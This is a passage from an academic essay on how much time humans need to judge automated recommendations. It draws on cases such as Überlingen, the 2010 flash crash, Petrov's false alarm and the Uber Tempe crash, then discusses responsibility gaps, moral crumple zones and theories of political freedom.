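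On this view, an officer who approves a target from Lavender after 20 seconds may have less control than one who carefully plans the use of a weapon that nobody can call back. Wood therefore agrees with step 2 about the hurried officer but would not necessarily respond by giving that officer more time.

Wood considers the objection that whoever sets the parameters of a recommending system has also made a decision in advance. He replies that the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, while a recommending system produces its answer before the person gets involved. But this compares a careful user of one technology with a careless user of the other. A commander could accept the manufacturer's default targeting settings without thinking about them, and that would also be offloading. Wood also accepts that good design and training can prevent offloading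 in decision support. The distinction seems to describe how people use a system rather than what kind of system it is.

Devitt and Wood both move the time that control takes to an earlier stage, and neither gives a reason to think that it takes none. Whether earlier time is an adequate replacement depends on how well people can judge a situation before it exists, and the answer differs across three well-known cases.

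### The Überlingen collision

Many airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The equipment on the two aircraft coordinates these instructions so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The aircraft were at the same altitude when an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to descend, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed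 them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the conflict, but the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction, so the Boeing descended too.

The case for obeying TCAS is that each crew's best move depends on what the other crew does, and they have no time to confer. If both follow the coordinated instructions, each can rely on the other to go the opposite way. If one crew follows its own judgement instead, the other can no longer rely on it, even if that judgement is sound. The controller could not have resolved the conflict either, because his equipment did not show him what TCAS had instructed the crews to do.

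But Überlingen was also a failure of prior control. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. People with more time could have settled beforehand whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller, but they left that decision to a crew with about 35 seconds to make it.

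The air navigation company's arrangements for the night had failed as well. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen without his knowledge. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a warning but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

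Three months later, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The exception still leaves pilots some judgement. But checking for an obvious danger takes less time than deciding whether to trust the controller or the machine, so a clear rule reduces J to something pilots can manage.

### The five-second pause

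Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* explains why people increasingly have to prepare their responses in advance. Computers keep getting faster while people do not, so more processes can go wrong before anyone understands what is happening. In financial markets, trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. When there is no time for a considered decision, people may still be able to start actions they planned earlier, which Sandberg calls "cached" actions.

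On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators found that a large automated sale of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market as a whole, had helped set off the fall. As the futures fell, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

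The pause plausibly helped the recovery by interrupting a cycle in which trading programs reacted to one another's sales, although the order of events does not prove that it did. Five seconds was hardly enough for a trader to find out what was happening. If the pause worked, it was because the exchange had decided beforehand when to stop trading, so it is poor evidence that people make better decisions with a few extra seconds.

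The safeguard also covered only part of the problem. Some individual shares traded for as little as a cent after the futures had begun to recover. The overall fall was too small to trigger a separate rule for halting the whole share market. Sandberg warns that such circuit breakers stop the events their designers described but may let others through, which creates a false sense of security. The exchanges repaired part of the damage afterwards by cancelling many of the most extreme trades. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares the following month.

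### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass genuine warnings up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he doubted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

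The designers had not foreseen this error, so following the system's output would have meant passing on a false warning. Petrov used knowledge that the system did not take into account, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. He had only minutes, but he knew the system well, which fits the evidence that experts sometimes need little time.

This case does not show that people should generally trust their judgement over a warning system. Petrov later said he had not been certain, and he is famous because he turned out to be right. If an officer had dismissed a real attack for similar reasons, that case would support the opposite rule. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning.

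His choice also depended on how much time he had. Sandberg puts a missile's flight time at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. An officer in Delhi with the same doubts might have no time to wait for radar. Planners could, for example, write a rule that a satellite warning never counts as an attack until radar confirms it. But this would leave even less time to respond to a real attack, and whoever wrote the rule would have to accept that risk in advance.

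### When prior control is enough

The cases suggest four conditions under which people can safely do their thinking beforehand:

- *The situation is foreseen.* The planners have considered the kind of case that arises, including the ways in which the system may fail.
- *The limits can be stated.* People can express what they want as a rule that the system or its users can apply without settling the difficult questions themselves.
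- *Error is detectable.* Someone, or an independent safeguard, can notice that the plan is going wrong before the harm becomes irreversible.
- *The plan is revised in time.* People can change it when circumstances change or when experience reveals a fault.

| Condition | Überlingen | Market crash of 2010 | Petrov's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation foreseen | Yes for converging aircraft; the conflict with a controller was left unresolved | Yes for the futures, but not for individual shares | No |
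| Limits can be stated | Yes | Yes, as a trigger based on prices | Only partly, since Petrov relied on general knowledge |
| Error detectable | The copilot noticed the conflict, but the crew did not act on it | Yes, and exchanges could cancel trades | Yes, if there was time to wait for radar |
| Plan revised in time | No | Not for individual shares | No; Petrov departed from it instead |

The three cases help to show where Wood's argument is weak, though they cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient. His anti-tank weapon can meet the conditions on foresight and clear limits. Once it is off the loop, however, nobody can correct an error or revise the plan, so the limits of place and time must be narrow enough to leave little opportunity for the situation to change. An hour's operation over an empty field may be acceptable, but a week near a road is much harder to defend because a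 vehicle's use can change there, like that of the bus in the ICRC's example.

The conditions also apply when someone defends a rushed approval by pointing to earlier decisions. Cigna's lawyers in effect relied on prior control when they cited the company's coverage policies. That defence would succeed if the policies covered the cases that came up and someone could detect and correct mistaken refusals. But when few patients appeal, the company has little reason to revise the policies.

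### General-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment. Wood says his reasoning applies beyond weapons, with modifications. But agents fit his restrictions badly, because he says responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time, and he excludes systems that learn while operating.

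Foresight is the condition that most clearly fails. Such an agent appeals to users because they don't have to specify the steps or even know what they will be. A person who asks an agent to "sort out the supplier's complaint" may not have considered that it could offer a refund, disclose an internal email or cancel the contract. By Wood's standard, the agent extends the user's will only as far as the user can reasonably foresee its actions.

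The condition on stating limits fails only in part. Some limits are as firm as the range of a weapon. An agent without access to a bank account cannot make a payment from it, however it interprets its instructions. Other limits, such as "do nothing the customer would object to", are ones the agent has to interpret, just as a vessel that attacks "threats" has to determine what counts as a threat.

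People may be able to detect errors, because software can record every step. But if an agent takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes, a person may read the record only after the agent has sent an email. Revision is easier than with a missile because the user can stop the agent and give it new instructions, but this advantage disappears if the agent works overnight and nobody is watching.

It is less clear whether an agent counts as learning in the field if its underlying model stays fixed but it saves notes from earlier tasks or reads new instructions on a web page. Wood does not discuss this case. He excludes systems that learn in the field because people must keep ultimate control over the program, and the same worry arises if stored notes or a stranger's text can change what the agent does next.

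Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that giving a machine a model of human values may be the only feasible kind of prior control when highly capable machines work on complex tasks. They add that such systems would need especially thorough evaluation. Even if this is the only feasible kind of prior control, it may not be good enough, and users could also decide not to give the task to an agent that fails the conditions.

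A less drastic option for many tasks is to set firm limits in advance and require a person's approval for irreversible steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day and each takes two minutes to judge. A reviewer would need six hours and 40 minutes to approve them all, but only 20 minutes if ten are irreversible and the rest need no approval. However, someone has to identify those ten beforehand, and any harmful step they miss would go ahead without review.

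## Responsibility when there was no time to think

A reviewer who approves an AI agent's irreversible steps is also the obvious person to blame if one of them does harm. According to step 3 of the argument, this reviewer is not fully responsible without enough time to judge. That depends on what "responsible" means, because the word covers at least three things:

- *Blameworthiness*: the person did something wrong and has no adequate excuse.
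- *Answerability*: the person owes others an explanation of the decision.
- *Legal liability*: a court can make the person pay compensation or can punish them.

Suppose a bank clerk has eight seconds to approve a program's recommendation to freeze an account, and freezes the account of an innocent customer who is about to buy a house. The lack of time may excuse the clerk from blame, but the clerk still has a duty to explain the decision, and the lack of time makes that hard. The clerk could honestly say, "I had eight seconds and saw only a risk score," but that would give the customer no reason for freezing that particular account.

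Whether the short decision time affects legal liability depends on the rule. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm however careful they were, so the eight seconds make no difference. Under negligence, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, including the time available. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the customer would probably sue the bank even if the clerk were partly to blame.

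### The excuse and the earlier choice

Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses: that a person didn't know what they were doing, and that they couldn't help it. Having too little time can give a person both. The clerk could not have found out about the house in eight seconds, and so could not have taken it into account.

Lack of time excuses people only for what they had no time to do. If the screen had shown "house purchase, confirmed by solicitor" in large letters, eight seconds would have been enough, and the clerk couldn't have used this excuse. A clerk who habitually clicks after two seconds can't use it either, unless the other six seconds would have made no difference.

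The usual reply is that a person can be responsible for harm they had no time to prevent if an earlier choice led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for deciding to drive. This reply works only if the person had a reasonable alternative when they made that choice and could have foreseen both the later lack of control and the kind of harm it could cause.

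The clerk made such a choice by accepting the job. But many people learn how fast they have to work only after they start, and some cannot afford to leave. The case for blaming the clerk grows stronger as the months pass and the mistakes become obvious, especially if there is a safe way to report them. Even then, the clerk is to blame for taking part or keeping quiet, not for misjudging this customer, whom the clerk never had the chance to judge.

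The reply applies more strongly to the manager who set the quota. The manager had days to think and could easily have worked out the time per case. The designer who chose the length of the window also had time, but may not have known how many alerts each clerk would handle. If the designer assumed 20 alerts an hour and the manager assigned 200, each can blame the other. But either could have asked the other, so both may be negligent.

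This makes it less likely that rushed approvals create a responsibility gap. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, summarises the dispute over such gaps. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning system does, because nobody can predict it. Köhler and colleagues reply that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. The argument from unpredictability is weaker when the problem is time, because a manager can easily predict that a clerk with eight seconds will miss a wrong recommendation, even though the manager cannot predict which one will be wrong.

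### Sudden emergencies in negligence law

Under the sudden-emergency doctrine, American courts have long judged people who had no time to think by what a reasonable person would do in the same unexpected emergency, even if calm reflection would have led to a better choice. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi to escape his pursuers. The driver braked suddenly and leapt out, and the moving taxi injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver had not been negligent.

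The standard is still reasonable care under the circumstances, which include the emergency. Some American states have therefore dropped the separate jury instruction on emergencies as unnecessary.

The doctrine's limits resemble the reply about earlier choices. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, provides that people who act reasonably in an emergency can still be liable for wrongful conduct that produced it. A driver who speeds around a blind bend cannot escape liability by swerving sensibly at the last moment. The emergency must also be unexpected, so the doctrine does not cover dangers people should have anticipated.

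The doctrine might help a clerk who faces an unusual surge of alerts, but an eight-second limit that applies every working day is hardly an unexpected emergency. The doctrine's limits matter most for the bank, which could not use a shortage of time it had created as a defense. Under the ordinary rules of negligence, the clerk could still point out that nobody could have done better in eight seconds.

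### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The operator behind the wheel was a human on the loop, meaning she was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

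The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object | |
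| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; could no longer steer around her; began a one-second delay | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | | Braked |

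The system took so long to recognise the danger partly because it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified it. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the system had no record of her movement, so it often treated her as stationary or as something travelling along the next lane.

Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system used this second to check the hazard and calculate another path, while the operator could take control. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began. If it then found that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would sound the alert and slow down gently, but would not brake as hard as it could to make the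 collision less severe.

A rough calculation shows that the alert came too late for the operator to stop the car before impact. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, a car travelling at 44.6 miles an hour needs about 22 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact. The alert came 0.9 seconds after that. An alert at the start of the delay would have left only a tenth of a second to react. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have had to recognise the danger at least 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system still placed Herzberg outside the car's path.

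This calculation ignores swerving and the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed, but it indicates that an operator who waited for the alert could not have stopped in time. She had to be watching the road already. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A central question was what the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not used either of her phones until she called for help, KQED reported. The police had determined that she was watching an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a show, and a camera in the car recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where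 she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Lack of time therefore excuses Vasquez only for the last second or so. She could do almost nothing once she looked up, but on the NTSB's account she had so little time because she had looked away. Her case would be stronger if she had been reading the interface. Operators had to use it to report unusual events, so Uber would have been requiring her to watch both the interface and the road.

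The reply about earlier choices also applies to Uber. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, without fully replacing them. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that usually works. Uber could have foreseen this, and its managers had months to prepare for it.

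The sudden-emergency doctrine would probably have helped neither Vasquez nor Uber. Vasquez's job was to watch for events like a pedestrian in the road, and she helped create the emergency by looking away. Uber did not have to decide anything in a hurry. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil court decided how to divide the fault.

Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

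### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system as a whole fails, this person takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputations of the system and the people who designed and managed it.

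Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank, so the operators were working from wrong information. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe involved.

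A moral crumple zone can arise even when people have time to act. In 2009, Air France Flight 447, Elish's other main example, crashed into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after its speed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough time to recover at first. They failed partly because the alarms were confusing, the controls did not show each pilot what the other was doing, and they had little practice at flying by hand.

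Certification rules can nevertheless shift blame to the operator by specifying how much time a system must give them to respond. As Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone. A guaranteed period may therefore protect the manufacturer more than the operator, especially if the regulator bases it on an optimistic estimate of how quickly people react, as with the four-second assumption for the Boeing 737 MAX.

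Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, although she wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone. She notes that the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but left open charges against the operator. The later prosecution of the operator, Vasquez, fits Elish's account. But Vasquez is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she probably had enough control to prevent the death if she had watched the road, although she may still have received too much of the blame.

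Elish's article concerns how the public perceives blame, and its evidence comes from a few famous accidents. *In the loop, out of sync* tests similar perceptions in two online experiments. The 780 participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff and its board.

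Whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop made little difference to the ratings. In the second experiment, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the story violated the conditions of tracking and tracing, but their ratings of the nurse didn't change significantly. This supports Elish's claim that blame stays with the person closest to the harm, even when people recognise that others designed the system badly. The ratings don't establish how much blame the nurse deserved. The amount of time the nurse had might also have changed the ratings, but the abstract reports no test of this.

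### Liable but not in control

Elish describes how the wrong person gets blamed, but not how an investigator could identify that person beforehand. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) offers a way to do this. He calls a process *quasi-automated* if the human only rubber-stamps what the machine proposes. His examples include border guards, who have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Facebook moderators, who often have a few seconds to judge a post. An organisation can present such decisions as human and so avoid the rules for fully automated ones. A witness made the same complaint to a Canadian parliamentary committee about processes in which somebody looks over a decision for three to five seconds (openparliament.ca).

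Wagner proposes seven criteria, and time comes first. The table below applies them to Tempe.

| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | 0.2 seconds after the alert, but several seconds for someone watching the road |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified | The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge as factors |
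| Liability | The person carries a large share of legal liability | Prosecutors charged only the operator |
| Support | The person has little help with a demanding task | Uber had removed the second operator |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | The operator had to make up for what the system could not handle |
| Information | The person lacks relevant information | The system gave no alert when it detected the emergency |
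| Agency | The person cannot change the outcome, or rarely does | The operator could take control at any moment |

Most of the criteria suggest quasi-automation, but qualification and agency suggest otherwise. Wagner sets no thresholds or weights, so his list doesn't settle a mixed case like this one. The list is more useful to designers, who can use it to see when the operator of a planned system will have little time or information.

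Two of the criteria can also mislead. Surgeons carry heavy liability because they have a lot of control, so liability is a warning sign only when control is missing. And a person may rarely overrule a machine because the machine is rarely wrong.

Wagner cites research in which drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. These figures may not conflict with the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator could have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber required its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. An operator who followed these rules would have had less to do before taking over. The disagreement is instead about whether a company can expect anyone to stay that alert for hours while the car drives itself.

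He concludes that people with little agency should carry little liability. He favours the "just culture" of European aviation law, which does not punish front-line staff for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence. Under such a rule, a clerk who had eight seconds to decide would normally escape punishment, but Vasquez might not if she had chosen to watch television while supervising a car.

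### Four responsibility gaps

Whether there was a responsibility gap in Tempe depends on the kind of responsibility in question. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. There was none in the Tempe crash, because both the operator and Uber's managers had made avoidable choices that contributed to the death. Prosecutors charged only the operator, but leaving someone blameworthy unpunished does not create a culpability gap.

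A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain to one another what they and their systems did. Vasquez could explain where she was looking but not why the car kept driving. Investigators could later work out why from the car's data, so this gap was partly temporary. It may last longer when someone approves a recommendation in seconds. A log can show what the system proposed and when the person clicked, but the person may have had no reason for investigators to recover.

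A *public accountability gap* concerns the explanations that public institutions owe to citizens. Arizona allowed Uber to test its cars without a safety-focused approval process, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. Officials had no application process in which they might have asked Uber how long its operators would have to respond.

An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people involved are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. In Tempe, for example, the operator had stopped watching, and Uber had not taken her likely inattention seriously. Constant time pressure can produce the same gap, because reviewers who never have time to find mistakes may stop looking for them.

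Step 3 is therefore right about one kind of blame. A decider who had too little time to decide, through no fault of their own, is not to blame for misjudging the case. But someone else may still be to blame, since someone usually set the pace. A culpability gap is more likely if the time pressure came from outside, for example from an enemy attack that nobody could have anticipated.

### A decision that someone has owned

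Blame matters mainly when a decision turns out badly, but Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that even a correct decision can deny people respect they are owed. When a judge sentences a defendant or a doctor makes a grave decision about a patient, the defendant or patient deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. To give it, someone must endorse the decision for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for their life.

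Susienka argues that software cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Its predictions also come from data about other people, but the defendant deserves a judgement about their own case. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also harm their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society.

Susienka doubts that a compromise in which software recommends and a person approves is enough. The approver faces psychological and institutional pressure to accept the output, and the arrangement puts more distance between the decider and the affected person. If approval could meet the requirement at all, it would have to involve more than a signature.

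The article does not state how much time this takes. It concentrates on less urgent decisions and sets aside weapons and vehicles, where people often have no time to take back control. But its requirement implies some minimum, because a decider has to find out who the person is and what is at stake before endorsing anything for that person. Cigna's doctors could not have done this if they signed fifty refusals in ten seconds, even if every refusal was correct.

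Taking responsibility for a decision can also require more time than reaching the right one. If the law prescribes a fixed sentence for an offence, the judge knows the correct sentence as soon as the jury convicts, so J, the time needed for a sound judgement, is close to zero. On Susienka's view, the defendant would still be entitled to a judge who considered what the sentence would do to them. This takes hardly any extra time when the decision-maker already knows the person well, as a family doctor may already know what a treatment would mean for a patient they have treated for twenty years.

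Thinking done before or after a decision does not seem to fully replace thinking at the time. A judge who helped write the sentencing guidelines has endorsed them for a type of offender, not for the particular person being sentenced. A manager who apologises for a mistaken refusal accepts the consequences, but that doesn't mean anyone considered the patient when the company made the decision.

A sceptic could reply that only the outcome matters to the affected person. Many patients would presumably prefer a machine's accurate decision to a thoughtful doctor's worse one. Susienka concedes that people may sometimes reasonably choose the machine and does not want to forbid it. The requirement is also hard to check, because a judge can spend an hour on a case without thinking about the defendant's life, and the record would look the same as if they had.

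A right to a human decision would also take a lot of staff time to apply everywhere. If an office handled 2,400 cases a day and each took ten minutes to review, it would need 400 hours of review daily, or about 57 reviewers working seven hours each. Susienka limits the right to some high-stakes cases, probably those involving liberty, health or close relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. Denying someone life-saving treatment would clearly qualify, but denying a $350 blood test might not.

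## Decision time and political freedom

Step 4 of the argument for reserving time is that people are less free when they must decide without time to think, or when others decide about them in that way. This is a stronger claim than that people deserve considered decisions, because a tenant may deserve a considered decision about their home and still be no less free when an official decides in a hurry. Whether step 4 is true depends on what freedom is, which philosophers dispute. The answer may also differ between the decider, the affected person and the citizen, whose parliament and courts have to keep pace with automated systems.

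Three invented cases help to separate the competing ideas of freedom:

- *The manager case.* A caseworker in a housing benefit office has ten minutes to accept or reject each recommendation by a program to stop a tenant's payments. The manager could cut this to ten seconds at any time without asking anyone, but never does.
- *The grid case.* A fault is spreading through a power network, and an operator has 20 seconds to approve or refuse a program's proposal to cut off one district. The physics of the network sets the limit, and nobody can change it.
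- *The ranking case.* The caseworker has an hour for each tenant, but the program has already ranked the options, with "stop payments" at the top, before the caseworker opens the file.

### Four ideas of freedom

Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, as being able to "act unobstructed by others" (quoted in Hamilton, 2025, *Digital Domination*). Philosophers disagree about what counts as obstruction. Ian Carter counts only prevention, which makes an option impossible. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, uses a wider definition that he thinks Berlin broadly supports. On this definition, people interfere with a choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these things.

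Time already matters under these definitions. Pettit counts writing to a newspaper by letter or by email as one option if the difference doesn't matter to the writer. But it does matter to a conscientious caseworker whether she rejects a recommendation after reading the file or without reading it. A manager who actually cut her decision time to ten seconds would therefore remove an option, and even Carter could count that as a loss of freedom.

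Pettit defends freedom as non-domination, under which a power to interfere reduces a person's freedom even if it is never used. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak, so the worker speaks only by permission. For domination to exist, the person with the power must know they have it, but the dominated person need not know. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house or having access to material resources. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power.

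A third idea is autonomy, which means governing oneself by values and judgements one has had a chance to examine. It is close to Berlin's idea of positive liberty as being one's own master. Theories of autonomy usually require some reflection, but they differ on how much and on whether it must happen at the time of the decision.

In *Deliberative Freedom* (2008), Christian Rostbøll argues that people become free partly by reasoning with others, because they form and test their opinions in discussion instead of arriving with finished preferences. Holdo's conference abstract, *Deliberative Freedom and the AI–Military–Industrial Complex*, divides this freedom into listening and responding to others, contributing to public debate, and reflecting critically on the setting of that debate. Holdo calls the last of these a "space for thinking" and argues that military and surveillance uses of AI threaten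 it, as do states that criminalise peaceful dissent. The space consists of conditions for criticism rather than a length of time, though people need some time to use it.

### Time as a political good

Rakowski (2017) points out in *Free Time*, a review of Julie Rose's book of the same name, that egalitarian theories of justice usually concern material resources and opportunities and do not directly address time. Rose argues that citizens are entitled to a fair share of free time, meaning time they can spend on their own ends after meeting their basic needs. She reasons that formal liberties are of little use to people with no time to exercise them.

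The timing of free time matters as well as the amount. Rose (2017), in *Justice and the Resource of Time*, describes a distribution-centre worker who has enough free hours but never knows when they will come, because his employer can require overtime without notice. She concludes that people also need some free time in common with others, and either control over when they are free or a predictable schedule with usable periods of free time.

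Robert Goodin and his colleagues proposed a measure of *discretionary time* that governments can calculate from surveys. For a week of 168 hours, it is

discretionary time = 168 − (hours needed to earn a poverty-level income + half the median housework + 80% of the median personal care)

Suppose the poverty level is £300 a week and the medians are 20 hours of housework and 70 hours of personal care. Someone who earns £15 an hour needs 20 hours of paid work, 10 of housework and 56 of personal care, which leaves 82 discretionary hours. At £30 an hour, they would have 92.

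This measure is of little use for understanding the caseworker's situation. If the caseworker earns £15 an hour and works 40 hours, half of those hours count as discretionary, even if a quota controls every minute. Rose's theory does not directly cover those hours either, because time to judge a case at work isn't free time. Both accounts apply more naturally to the tenant, who has to find time to appeal. Goodin himself cautions in *Freeing Up Time* (2017) that policies on time can give people only limited control over how they use it, and that anyone able to change the world more radically would have far more important priorities.

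One of Rose's objections to Goodin is that he defines necessary time by what people typically spend, which competition or social pressure may have pushed too low or too high. An office that set its review time from the median of its own logs would make the same mistake. If a quota had already pushed most caseworkers down to ten seconds, the office would treat ten seconds as normal. It should instead start from J, the time a sound judgement needs.

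Elizabeth Cohen's *The Political Value of Time* (2018) is about how states use time to grant and withhold rights, for example through years of residence before naturalisation or the length of prison sentences. Time is easy to measure and seems to treat people alike, so governments use it as a proxy for things that are harder to measure, such as a newcomer's attachment to a country. A rule that guaranteed ten minutes per case would similarly use time as a proxy for judgement.

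Other theorists study the pace of whole societies. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman argued that the separation of powers rests on the assumption that legislatures deliberate slowly about rules for the future, courts judge past acts, and the executive responds quickly to the present. As social and economic life speeds up, power tends to move to the executive because it can act fastest. Hartmut Rosa's *Social Acceleration* describes technology, social change and the pace of life as speeding one another up. According to *Latency and Human Agency*, Rosa sees this acceleration as the way modern institutions sustain themselves, not as an accident. Democratic politics cannot speed up as much, so it falls behind.

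The table shows whether each account implies a loss of freedom in the three cases.

| Account | Manager case | Grid case | Ranking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | No, except in proportion to the risk of a cut | No, because no person obstructs anyone | On Pettit's wider definition, if the ranking misleads; on Carter's, no |
| Non-domination | Yes, if the power is unchecked | No, unless someone's unchecked choice made the window short | Yes, if someone can alter the ranking at will |
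| Autonomy | Not while the ten minutes last | The operator cannot reflect, but may have done so earlier | Yes, if the ranking replaces the person's own reflection |
| Deliberative freedom | Only if fear keeps staff from objecting | Not if people could debate the plan beforehand | Yes, if nobody can question how the options arose |
| Free or discretionary time (Rose, Goodin) | Not directly | No | No |
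| Time as a measure of rights (Cohen) | Not if all tenants get equal time | No | Possibly, because the hour no longer stands for judgement |
| Acceleration (Scheuerman, Rosa) | No | Only if social pressure, not physics, made the window short | Yes, if faster actors set the agenda |

### A window that a manager could shorten

In the manager case, defenders of non-interference would say that the caseworker suffers no interference, because the manager never shortens the ten-minute window. Pettit would answer that the caseworker has those ten minutes only because the manager allows it.

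Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that an account based on non-interference can explain most of this complaint. If there is some chance that the manager will cut the ten-minute window, the caseworker can already expect less freedom. And if the caseworker has to flatter the manager to keep the window, they can no longer combine taking the full time with speaking frankly. The two accounts then disagree only about a manager who is certain never to interfere. No real office can offer that certainty, since managers change and budgets shrink, so on both accounts the caseworker has some reason to want a rule.

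Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, thinks people object more fundamentally to subordination, or ranking below someone else, than to domination. As Pettit reads him, a stronger party may undo subordination by declining to use or endorse their power, so a manager who never alters the decision window might already have done enough to undo it. This restraint would not end domination, because the manager could still change their mind.

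However, Pettit's emphasis on basic liberties weakens the caseworker's claim. Deciding whether other people keep their benefits is a power that comes with a job, not one of the choices a person needs to live as a free citizen, and tenants would be unlikely to want caseworkers to treat it as a personal liberty.

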